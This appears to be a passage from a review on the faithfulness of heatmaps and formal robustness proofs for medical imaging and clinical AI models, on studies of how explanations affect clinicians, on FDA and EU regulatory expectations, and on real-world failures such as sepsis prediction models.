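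They also tried a network with about 110,000 parameters on colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, for which the exact method ran out of time or memory. With ε at 2/255, FAME took an average of 32 minutes on a powerful GPU and freed 476 of the 1,024 pixels, leaving more than half the picture fixed. The paper reports an average of only 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure and does not explain why this is lower, even though the final step can only free more pixels.

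An explanation that contains most of the image is of little use to a radiologist. A smaller ε shrinks the explanation, but if ε is so small that no allowed change can alter the model's answer, the explanation is empty. In a CT window of 400 HU, an ε of 2/255 is still smaller than ordinary noise, so the guarantee would not cover a repeat scan, where the pixels that the explanation holds fixed would change too.

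Patient records suit the method better because they have few inputs and each has a meaning. If a patient's sex is not in the explanation, the proof shows that changing the recorded sex would not change the decision, even if the other free inputs also changed in any allowed way. The presence of sex in the explanation does not prove discrimination, because the decision may change only when sex and another input change together. The flip test checks whether changing sex alone changes the decision.

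## Using visual explanations to find errors, and what they do to clinicians' judgement

Even a faithful explanation helps only if someone draws the right conclusion from it. Heatmaps have helped auditors find serious faults in models, but there is little evidence that they help clinicians notice when a model is wrong. Auditors check a model before release, using thousands of images, and can alter a scan and run the model again. A clinician has a single patient's image and may have only about a minute to decide whether to accept the model's answer.

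### Side markers and shoulders in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a model in the same way to find out what such networks learn. They drew the infected cases from a collection of 408 X-rays taken from scientific papers and websites, and the uninfected cases from more than 112,000 X-rays made at a single US hospital. The model could therefore use any difference between the two sources, however trivial, to tell infected cases from uninfected ones.

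The first warning came when the model lost half of its predictive performance on new data, X-rays from Valencia in Spain. Simpler networks did no better. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

They then drew heatmaps with a variant of integrated gradients that uses many baseline images instead of one. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the corners of the image or the shoulders. A generative model, trained to make uninfected X-rays resemble infected ones and vice versa, changed the lungs but also added or removed the left and right letters.

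These pictures only raised suspicions, so the researchers tested those suspicions by editing X-rays and running the model again. As a control, they repeated each edit 1,000 times with random patches of the same size.

| Edit | Model's odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Infected patient's X-ray gets the other X-ray's marker | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
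| Uninfected patient's X-ray gets the infected patient's marker | Multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Uninfected patient's shoulders moved to the top corners | Multiplied by about 710 | 4 of 1,000 |

The figures come from individual X-rays, so they don't give the average effect. But the comparison with random patches is convincing evidence that the model used the markers and the position of the shoulders in these images.

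DeGrave and colleagues also found that testing a model at a new hospital can fail to reveal a shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the familiar and the new hospital, a model that relies on sex will keep some of its accuracy at the new one and appear to have learned about the disease.

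Shortcuts are easier to recognise in patient records because every entry has a name. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of intensive care deaths in which a priest's visit was a strong predictor. A doctor can see at once why that is a poor basis for treatment and why the predictions would go wrong if visiting habits changed.

### Dermatologists compare generated images

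A heatmap highlights regions of an image, so it is poorly suited to revealing a shortcut based on a property of the whole image, such as its colour. In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues instead used counterfactual images to audit five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions (*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*).

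For each classifier, researchers trained generative models to turn a photograph into two similar versions, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant. Two dermatologists, who did not know which was which, independently chose the version that looked more like melanoma and wrote down every difference they saw. Between them, they examined thousands of these images.

The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also use. But the dermatologists noted differences in the surrounding skin too, such as its hair, texture and pinkness. To test the effect of pinkness, the researchers shifted the colour of 20,260 images and ran the classifiers again. A pinker tint lowered the malignancy score of DeepDerm, a copy of a well-known academic classifier, by up to 0.17. It raised the score of Scanoma, one of the apps. Both effects matched the dermatologists'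 notes, and they imply that a change in lighting or camera settings could alter a diagnosis.

The researchers could reliably change only one of these features, colour, on its own. This limitation matters most for skin tone, because the surrounding skin was often darker in the malignant version and the generative models could not separate skin tone from the darkness of the photograph. The audit therefore gives a good reason to test these classifiers on patients with dark skin, but does not prove that they respond to skin tone itself. It could also miss any pattern that the dermatologists could not see or describe.

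### Shortcuts that the auditor does not suspect

A radiologist who sees a side marker highlighted in a visual explanation knows that something may be wrong. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied cases where the auditor has no such clue. They deliberately trained networks to rely on shortcuts, for example by adding a hospital tag only to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. Other networks learned to rely on stripes or a blurred background.

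The researchers first tested whether each network relied on the shortcut. They called a network flawed if adding the shortcut to a clean image changed its prediction to the linked class more than 85% of the time, and sound if it did so less than 10% of the time. They then measured the structural similarity (1 for identical images) between each tagged image's heatmap and an ideal map that highlighted only the tag.

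| Heatmap method | Hands: flawed network | Hands: sound network | Knees: flawed network | Knees: sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided backpropagation (a variant of gradient saliency) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The sound networks made almost no use of the tag, so their heatmaps should not have resembled the ideal map. But their heatmaps scored close to those of the flawed networks, and for SmoothGrad on knee X-rays the scores were almost equal. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on the tag, which is why the marker swap in the COVID-19 study was important.

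An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one, where a heatmap has no tag to highlight. For three of the four methods, the flawed and sound networks produced rather different maps of clean hand X-rays, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39. But a real auditor has no sound copy of the network to compare with the flawed one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may still detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing the methods. The differences between the maps are consistent with this, but the auditor would still need a way to recognise them. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

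Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings for the flawed classifier:

| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Training images with the most influence | 3 | 3 |
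| TCAV, a concept-based method | 3 | 2 |

Heatmaps made participants more hesitant, but only those who saw TCAV and had received a warning rejected the classifier. About half the participants had trained a model before, and none had to judge a medical image, so a specialist might do better.

### Reading concepts from a network's internal features

TCAV tests whether a network uses a concept that a person has named. To test for hospital tags, a developer collects images with and without tags and records the activations of one hidden layer for each. The developer then finds the direction v that best separates the two sets of activations. The TCAV score for a class is the share of its images for which

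(gradient of F with respect to the activations) · v > 0,

where F is the network's score for that class.

Suppose the hidden layer has two neurons, with average activations of (3, 1) for images with tags and (1, 1) for images without. The direction is then (1, 0). If the gradient for one image is (0.5, −0.2), its dot product with the direction is 0.5, so a stronger response to tags would raise the score for the class. If the product is positive for 90 of 100 images, the TCAV score is 0.9.

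Adebayo and colleagues found that TCAV gave fewer false alarms than heatmaps. But TCAV can find tags only if someone thinks to test for them, and it had difficulty detecting the blurred background even when the researchers tested for it.

An auditor can look for shortcuts without guessing them in advance by starting from the network's internal features. For each feature, the auditor collects the images that activate it most strongly and asks a doctor what they have in common. If they all carry a hospital tag, the shortcut is obvious even if nobody suspected it. In 2025, Frederik Pahde and colleagues applied such methods to four medical image datasets, then modified the networks to reduce their reliance on the shortcuts. This search works only if the images contain the shortcut and a person can recognise it.

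Much of what a network uses may still be unexplained. Researchers at Stanford describe DREAM, a method for finding the signals in medical images that networks use to infer demographic attributes. The signals they identified accounted for about 42% of the networks' performance in dermatology but only about 15% in radiology.

Researchers can also check the data instead of the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect a single property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can tell infected from uninfected patients in a dataset, any model trained on that dataset could use the same shortcut. COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, contained both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts, while three collections assembled by medical professionals contained neither. These tests don't cover side markers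 or shoulders, which would need their own.

### Heatmaps did not protect clinicians from a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the main experiment on clinicians. It included 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and estimated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

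Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned about half the clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

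| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heatmaps therefore did not fully protect clinicians from the model's bias, although they may have helped a little. If these averages held in practice, a model with heatmaps would do more harm than good once it was biased for more than about a third of patients.

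University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs, such as low bone density. Sarah Jabbour explains that clinicians could still be fooled because they first have to understand what a heatmap means. This may be especially difficult on a chest X-ray, where the ribs lie over the lungs, so a highlighted rib can look like a highlighted patch of pneumonia.

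### When explanations improve decisions

Other studies initially appear more favourable. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations of medical image models.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it directly | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
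| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong predictions | 6 | 2 |

Most of these studies were small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. Some of the positive results may come from seeing the model's prediction rather than the explanation. For example, the review counts a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain MRI scans as positive because their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%. But their accuracy was already 87.7% with the prediction alone, and the 0.8-point gain from adding a SmoothGrad heatmap was not statistically significant.

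The review found only one study that tested explanations in real time with patients. In that study, 45 emergency department physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps but did not change their diagnoses, and heatmaps cannot improve care if doctors' decisions stay the same, however good the model is.

The best results came from other kinds of explanation. In one study, showing clinicians similar examples raised their accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, 46 clinicians at six hospitals tested a model for pregnancy ultrasound that explained its output in terms of medical concepts. They found its outlines of the anatomy useful in 72.4% of cases. Clinicians can check an outline against the image much more easily than they can check a coloured patch. However, the second study's result reflects the clinicians' opinions of usefulness and does not show that they made better decisions.

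Heatmaps can also have modest practical benefits. In *Integrating Explainable Machine Learning in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, physicians who tried a tool for grading disease on chest X-rays liked being able to switch the heatmap on and off, which helped them compare the highlighted areas with what they saw themselves. Several said they would need to use the tool for longer before deciding how far to trust it.

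### Eye doctors and surgeons

The evidence from ophthalmology is also discouraging. A 2024 review by Wong and colleagues of 24 studies that used saliency maps, summarised by Zeppieri, Gagliano and colleagues (2025) in *Augmented Decisions*, found that the maps do not yet improve interpretability or clinicians' trust. It advised against using them on their own as evidence that a model is valid. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports that the maps highlighted the parts of the optic disc that doctors consider important, but only for glaucoma cases in the researchers' own dataset. On images from other sources, this agreement disappeared and the models became less accurate.

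Surgeons may prefer a different kind of information. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (Khan, Adams and colleagues, October 2026) reports a survey of 47 neurosurgeons in 12 countries. The surgeons looked at a still image from pituitary surgery on which a model had outlined the anatomy, and rated five possible additions to it.

| Addition | Mean satisfaction (out of 5) |
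|---|---|
| Map of the model's certainty | 4.18 |
| Certainty score for each structure | 4.08 |
| Similarity of the scene to the training images | 3.80 |
| Two similar training images | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | 3.62 |

The saliency map had the lowest satisfaction score, but not statistically significantly lower than the two similarity displays. The surgeons ranked it second last of the five additions, ahead of the similar training images, and ranked neither significantly above the plain outline with no explanation. Some said the saliency map emphasised the most obvious anatomy instead of the boundaries where a mistake is most dangerous.

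The displays were mock-ups, so the survey measured preferences, not performance. A certainty map also helps only if the model is well calibrated. Even then, a surgeon has to decide how to act on the certainty it shows, and one participant asked whether 75% was good enough to drill next to the carotid artery.

### Reducing overreliance

A convincing explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In one study in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, researchers deliberately chose cases the model got wrong, and clinicians still followed it in 86% of them. The clinicians might have followed the model just as often without explanations, so this figure doesn't prove that the explanations were to blame. Better evidence comes from a study in which 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer with different amounts of explanation. More detail made the explanations harder to understand and lowered diagnostic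 accuracy, but did not significantly change trust.

The two studies with positive safety results used explanations designed to prevent automatic agreement. One made it harder to accept the model's answer, and the other presented contrasting explanations. Another simple precaution is to ask clinicians to record their own diagnosis before they see the prediction, so that they can compare the two.

A hospital can test whether its clinicians use an explanation by borrowing a control from *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. In ten cases, the researchers kept the recommended insulin dose but randomly reassigned the contributions shown for the patient's data in the explanation, without telling the doctors. If doctors accept a dose just as readily with a scrambled explanation as with the real one, they are not using the explanation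 to check the dose. For images, a hospital could similarly show some clinicians a heatmap from a different patient.

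## What regulators ask for and how they use visual evidence

A manufacturer must first satisfy a regulator, although a hospital can judge for itself whether a heatmap helps its clinicians. In the United States, the FDA's draft guidance of 7 January 2025 gives the most detailed account of what to submit. A manufacturer may depart from its recommendations if the alternative approach satisfies the law.

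FDA's AI guidance was still a draft in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that FDA has made finalising it a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. The final version could differ from the draft. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) reports that FDA received 46 comments, and that two trade associations, AdvaMed and MDMA, asked for a comprehensive revision.

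### Where a heatmap appears in the submission

If users can switch a heatmap or overlay on and off, FDA wants the manufacturer to list it in the device description as a configurable element, alongside items such as alert thresholds. The manufacturer should explain who can change the setting, whether it applies to one patient or a whole hospital network, and how users can tell what they have selected. It should also describe how the setting could affect users' decisions. A study in which every clinician sees the heatmap would not show this effect, because it does not measure how they perform with the heatmap off.

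Other information about the same heatmap belongs elsewhere in the marketing submission.

| Information | Where FDA wants it |
|---|---|
| Heatmaps and overlays that users can switch on or off | Device description |
| Pictures of the screens, sample reports, a recorded demonstration | Software description |
| What a visualisation means | Labelling |
| The risk that users misread the output | Risk management file |
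| Clinical studies, with results by subgroup | Performance testing |
| Software verification | Software testing, within the software documentation |
| Protection against attacks | Cybersecurity |
| Summary for the public | Administrative documentation |

The FDA asks manufacturers to explain in the labelling any visualisation that adds context to the model's output. For a Grad-CAM heatmap on a chest X-ray, a useful explanation would include a warning that the edge of a coloured area is not the edge of a lesion.

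### FDA's warning about explanation tools

FDA is cautious about explanations. In an appendix to the draft, it acknowledges that explanation tools and visualisations can make a model more transparent and raise users' confidence in its output, but warns that poorly designed or untested ones "could also significantly mislead users". It recommends that manufacturers validate them through appropriate testing. The warning is consistent with the experiments in which heatmaps failed to protect clinicians from a biased model.

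The draft does not specify which tests are appropriate. Its advice on usability concerns whether users can find, understand and apply information, and a heatmap can pass such a test without showing what the model relied on. A manufacturer therefore needs a separate check for that, such as randomising the weights or deleting the highlighted regions. The user study should also include cases that the model gets wrong, because otherwise users who trust it blindly will score perfectly.

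The FDA cautions that telling users about a significant clinical risk, such as through a warning label, may not adequately control that risk, including when the risk is poor performance in a subgroup.

### Subgroup results and their confidence intervals

The FDA recommends reporting performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, clinical site and equipment, with a confidence interval for every estimate. If users can choose between several cutoffs, the manufacturer should report subgroup performance at each one. These results belong in both the performance testing and the labelling.

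FDA's draft includes a fictional submission for software that screens electrocardiograms for "Disease X". The software was tested on 25,000 patients at five US health systems, 20% of whom had the disease. Its sensitivity was 84%, with a confidence interval of 82.9% to 85%, so the lower limit met the target of at least 75%. FDA left the intervals for subgroups as placeholders, but they are easy to estimate if we assume that 20% of each group had the disease.

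| Group | Patients with the disease | Sensitivity in the example | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3,775 | 85.3% | 84% to 86% |
| Black or African American | 680 | 82.9% | 80% to 86% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 65 | 81.6% | 70% to 89% |
| Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander | 15 | 83.6% | 59% to 95% |

For the two smallest groups, the data cannot rule out a sensitivity below the 75% target, even though the sensitivities are similar across groups. (The last figure is impossible with 15 patients, since finding 12 gives 80% and finding 13 gives 86.7%.) FDA asks for enough patients in each subgroup to make the results meaningful. It does not expect a subgroup to be large enough for a statistical test unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it.

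In the draft, FDA also warns that a model's reliance on a shortcut, such as a ruler in melanoma photographs, is hard to detect if the test data contain the same shortcut. It therefore recommends testing at sites that did not supply the development data, and suggests at least three geographically diverse US sites.

### Noise, rotation and deliberate attacks

For robustness, the FDA asks manufacturers to assess how the model performs under reasonably foreseeable changes in its inputs. The extent of this assessment depends on the risk. According to an appendix, image classifiers may be sensitive to shifts, rotations, changes in lighting and random noise, particularly when the images come from an ordinary smartphone camera.

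The draft discusses these changes as part of a precision study, which measures the same patient repeatedly. Repeatability is the agreement between measurements under the same conditions, and reproducibility is the agreement under different ones, such as another operator or device. Suppose five photographs of one mole get scores of 0.46, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54. The standard deviation is only 0.032, or 6.3% of the mean, but if the app reports "suspicious" from 0.50 upwards, three of the photographs get that label and two don't. A manufacturer should therefore also report how often the label changes.

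A precision study needs no biopsy or other reference standard, because it compares the model's outputs only with each other. It also covers real variation between photographs, which is hard to describe with a perturbation radius. But unlike a certificate, it doesn't cover changes that nobody photographed.

FDA treats deliberate changes to a model's inputs as a cybersecurity issue. It describes "model evasion", in which an attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. It suggests strict checks on inputs and adversarial training, training the model on deliberately altered examples. FDA acknowledges that this can reduce accuracy and asks manufacturers to explain how they handled the trade-off. Certified training involves a similar trade-off.

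The minimum tests in that section are fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed inputs, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. Neither necessarily covers evasion, in which small changes to an input flip the diagnosis. A CT scan with every pixel altered by one grey level is still a valid file, so a manufacturer could complete both tests without searching for such changes. That search would require a verifier or an attack algorithm.

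### FDA does not ask for a formal proof

FDA does not ask for a formal proof about a model anywhere in the draft. The word "prove" appears only in a suggestion to embed hidden watermarks that prove who owns the model. "Verification" refers to ordinary software testing.

A manufacturer may still submit a proof, which would fit best in the software testing documentation. The proof should be accompanied by the rule that was checked, the set of inputs, the verifier's settings, and how many checks ended in a proof, a counterexample, an unknown result or a timeout. FDA also asks manufacturers to explain any difference between the tested and released versions of the model, which would show whether the proof still applies. Before starting a long verification run, the manufacturer could ask reviewers how much weight they would give a proof, since FDA encourages early discussion of novel validation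 methods.

A proof would not replace the clinical study. For imaging devices that assist doctors, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the device.

### Plots that help reviewers judge performance

A heatmap that clinicians see is part of the device. Reviewers also use plots that summarise results for many patients, and they use these to answer different questions. For models that produce a risk score, the draft lists three such plots among the possible methods.

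A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every cutoff. It depends only on how the model ranks patients. If a developer halves every risk score, the curve stays the same, even though a patient with a true risk of 40% now gets a score of 20%.

A calibration plot would reveal that error, because it compares predicted risks with how often the disease occurred. But a plot that combines all patients can hide differences between groups. Suppose 100 women and 100 men all get a predicted risk of 30%, and 20 of the women and 40 of the men have the disease. The combined plot would show no error, because 60 of 200 is 30%. Separate plots would show that the model overestimates women's risk and underestimates men's.

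Decision curve analysis asks whether using the model does more good than harm. If a doctor would investigate any patient whose risk is at least t, the net benefit per patient is

(true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients.

In the Disease X example, FDA calculates 168 true positives and 136 false positives per 1,000 patients. At t = 20%, the net benefit is (168 − 136 × 0.25)/1,000 = 0.134, compared with zero for investigating everybody. At t = 60%, it falls to −0.036, so a doctor who gives false alarms that much weight would do better without the device. Whether the same test results support the device can thus depend on its intended use.

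All of these plots can mislead if the software has already discarded difficult cases. FDA warns about quality checks that reject "poor" images. If a device rejects 100 of 1,000 images that show the disease and finds the disease in 810 of the other 900, its sensitivity appears to be 90%. Counting the rejected images as misses, as FDA suggests for a worst-case analysis, gives 81%.

### What public summaries reveal

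The summaries FDA publishes for most authorisation decisions show that adding a picture to a device's output can change its regulatory category. Under US regulations, radiology triage software, which moves urgent scans up the queue, must not highlight a location in the original image. Software that shows radiologists a heatmap therefore falls outside that category and may need a reader study.

FDA's 2021 authorisation of Paige Prostate shows how the agency evaluates a visual aid. The software flags suspicious biopsy slides and marks the spot most likely to contain cancer. In the main study, 16 pathologists read 527 slides with and without the software, which raised their detection of cancer on individual slides by an average of 7.3 percentage points. This is good evidence that the flag and the mark together help pathologists, but the study did not separate their effects or test whether the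 mark accurately reflects the model's computation.

Many summaries contain much less. In 2024, Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed 692 authorised AI devices and found that only 3.6% of the summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity. In 2025, John Lin and colleagues found that 46.7% of 691 summaries did not report the study design. Neither figure measures how often manufacturers test heatmaps or robustness. Public summaries exclude trade secrets, so a test missing from the summary may still be in the confidential submission.

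### "Independently review the basis"

An explanation can help determine whether FDA regulates a piece of software. A 2016 US law excludes certain decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional and let them "independently review the basis" for its recommendations instead of relying primarily on them. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that FDA's current guidance on the exclusion, from January 2026, keeps the distinction between device and non-device software.

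The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so FDA still oversees an image-based cancer detector, however faithful its heatmaps are. It doesn't cover automated insulin systems either, because they analyse signals from a sensor and act on them.

Software that uses patient records can qualify. The follow-up score from the earlier example, v + 2d + wm, clearly does, because a doctor can check the arithmetic and disagree with the weights. A neural network that recommends sepsis treatment from 47 variables is much harder to review. A SHAP chart would show which variables moved the recommendation, but not whether they justify it. In its 2025 draft, FDA accepts that it may be impossible to explain a complex neural network well enough for a user to fully understand the basis for its recommendation. Adding a chart to such a model is therefore weak grounds for avoiding regulation.

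### Generative AI and the competency assessment

A model that drafts a radiology report can produce far more outputs than one that chooses between "tumour" and "no tumour". In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on such devices, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not draft guidance and sets no requirements, but FDA has begun working with developers. In 2026 it gave Breakthrough Device status to two products that draft chest X-ray reports, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. This status speeds up development and review but is not an authorisation.

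Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two scales that the FDA paper proposes for judging risk. One is the software's activity, from providing information to acting autonomously. The other is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Covington points out that FDA does not specify how much evidence each combination would require, or how the scales relate to the three existing device classes.

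FDA considers it impractical to test every input to a generative device, so it suggests a competency assessment inspired by how doctors qualify. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages:

1. Benchmarking tests clinical knowledge, safety behaviour, communication and how well the device generalises, without involving patients.
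2. Clinical confirmation checks that the device works in real or representative conditions. Depending on the risk, this could mean analysing past patient data, running the device silently alongside normal care, or conducting a randomised trial.

After release, the manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks and ask clinicians to review samples of the output. The FDA also asks whether stronger monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before release.

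The comparison with doctors has an important weakness. A doctor who answers questions about an X-ray correctly has almost certainly looked at it. But the vision-language model LLaVA-RAD hardly used the image, and a model like it could still do well on a badly designed benchmark. Benchmarks for imaging models should therefore include a control in which the image is missing or belongs to another patient. The second stage would help too, but only if it includes enough cases where the image contradicts the most likely answer.

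Many generative AI devices use a general-purpose model from another company, which may change the model without the device manufacturer's agreement. The FDA suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily file confidential information for device manufacturers to cite. The manufacturer would still have to evaluate the finished device and repeat any proof or heatmap test after the model changes.

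RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely varying advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but recommends that FDA refine them. RAPS also reports that, in an earlier round of comments, AdvaMed argued that FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new review pathways. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* predicts that the competency approach would almost certainly require changes to the law, so manufacturers should not design a submission around it yet.

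### The European Union

European manufacturers must follow the EU's medical device regulations, which require software to be repeatable, reliable and suitable for its intended use. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements for "high-risk" systems. A medical AI device is high-risk if it needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. Most diagnostic software needs this assessment.

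Three articles of the Act matter most here:

- Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and robustness and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. They must also describe any features that help to explain the output, where applicable.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, including by recognising their own tendency to rely on it too much.
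- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It explicitly mentions inputs designed to make a model fail.

None of these articles requires a heatmap or a formal proof, and Article 15 sets no perturbation radius or minimum certified robustness. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for a separate list of high-risk uses. A system is not on that list merely because it is a medical device.

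The Act lets manufacturers keep one technical file for both sets of rules, and the notified body checks the AI requirements during its normal assessment of the device. A robustness certificate could support the claim under Article 15, while the clinical evaluation under the device rules would still have to show that the device benefits patients.

These high-risk requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and member states provisionally agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed that most of these requirements should no longer apply directly to medical devices, and that the Commission could introduce them through the device rules. Manufacturers should therefore check the latest legal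 text before planning an assessment. Other parts of the Act already apply, including bans on certain practices (since February 2025) and rules for general-purpose models (since August 2025).

### Aviation regulators and formal methods

Aviation regulators have gone further with proofs, accepting formal methods as evidence for conventional aircraft software for more than a decade. They do so under DO-333, an industry standard for when a proof can replace certain tests. In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a study with Collins Aerospace on extending these methods to neural networks. The study used a network that predicts the remaining life of mechanical bearings, and examined properties such as whether small changes in the input cause only small changes in the prediction.

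Medical regulators could borrow this approach much more easily for dosing controllers than for cancer detectors, whose main requirement has no formula.

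## Why a verified and explained model can still fail in clinical use

The FDA authorises a device on evidence about one version of its model, tested on certain patients and equipment. A hospital then uses the device on different patients, often with different scanners. It also connects the device to its own software and eventually installs an update. Any of these steps can cause a failure that the original proofs and heatmaps did not reveal.

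### When patients and equipment differ from the development data

One of the best-documented failures involves a very simple model that Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, sold to hospitals to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. It is a logistic regression, which adds up a patient's data with fixed weights and turns the sum into a probability. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those patients (12%) had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

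Logistic regression is one of the easiest models to verify and explain. A verifier could prove in seconds that a small measurement error changes the score by no more than a stated amount, and the weights are a complete and faithful explanation of the score. The model still failed because its score was only loosely related to illness in Michigan's patients.

In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues found part of the reason a sepsis prediction model can fail in clinical use. With data from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above patients without it 87% of the time. With only data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the figure was 53%, barely better than chance. The model had apparently learned to recognise that doctors already suspected sepsis. A test on records that contain signs of that suspicion will not reveal this problem.

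The pandemic then changed the mix of patients in hospitals. At 24 US hospitals, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic even though the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020.

Equipment and working conditions can also make a model fail. When Google tried an eye-screening model in Thai clinics, the model rejected 21% of the first 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade, partly because nurses took them in badly lit rooms. Those rejections were visible, but a model that accepts poor images may get them wrong, as Zhang and colleagues found when they blurred images of bowel tissue.

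Recalls suggest that many problems come to light early. Branden Lee and colleagues reported in 2025 that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 authorised AI devices, some repeatedly, and that 43% of the 182 recalls came within a year of authorisation. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. (Some of these devices include hardware, so the recalls do not all reflect faults in a model.)

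A hospital can protect itself by running the model for a while with its outputs hidden from clinicians and comparing them with what happened to the patients. A hundred local sepsis cases would be enough to estimate the model's sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points. At Michigan's rate of sepsis, the hospital would need about 1,500 stays to collect that many cases.

### Running the check again on each new patient

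A robustness certificate for one patient's scan doesn't cover the next patient's, so the hospital has to verify the model again for each new scan or check whether the scan falls inside an already verified region.

Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, describe how to find regions of inputs where a network's answer is guaranteed not to change. They group examples that have the same label and lie close together, then use a verifier such as Marabou to find the radius of such a region around each group's centre. When the device is in use, a small program quickly measures the distance from each new input to the centres. If the input lies within the radius of one of them, the guarantee applies. Otherwise the device can pass the case to a person.

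One example is a network that predicts whether a driver will react slowly or quickly. The same guard could suit a dosing controller with five inputs, but it would be useless for CT slices because nearly every new patient's scan would fall outside every region and go to the radiologist.

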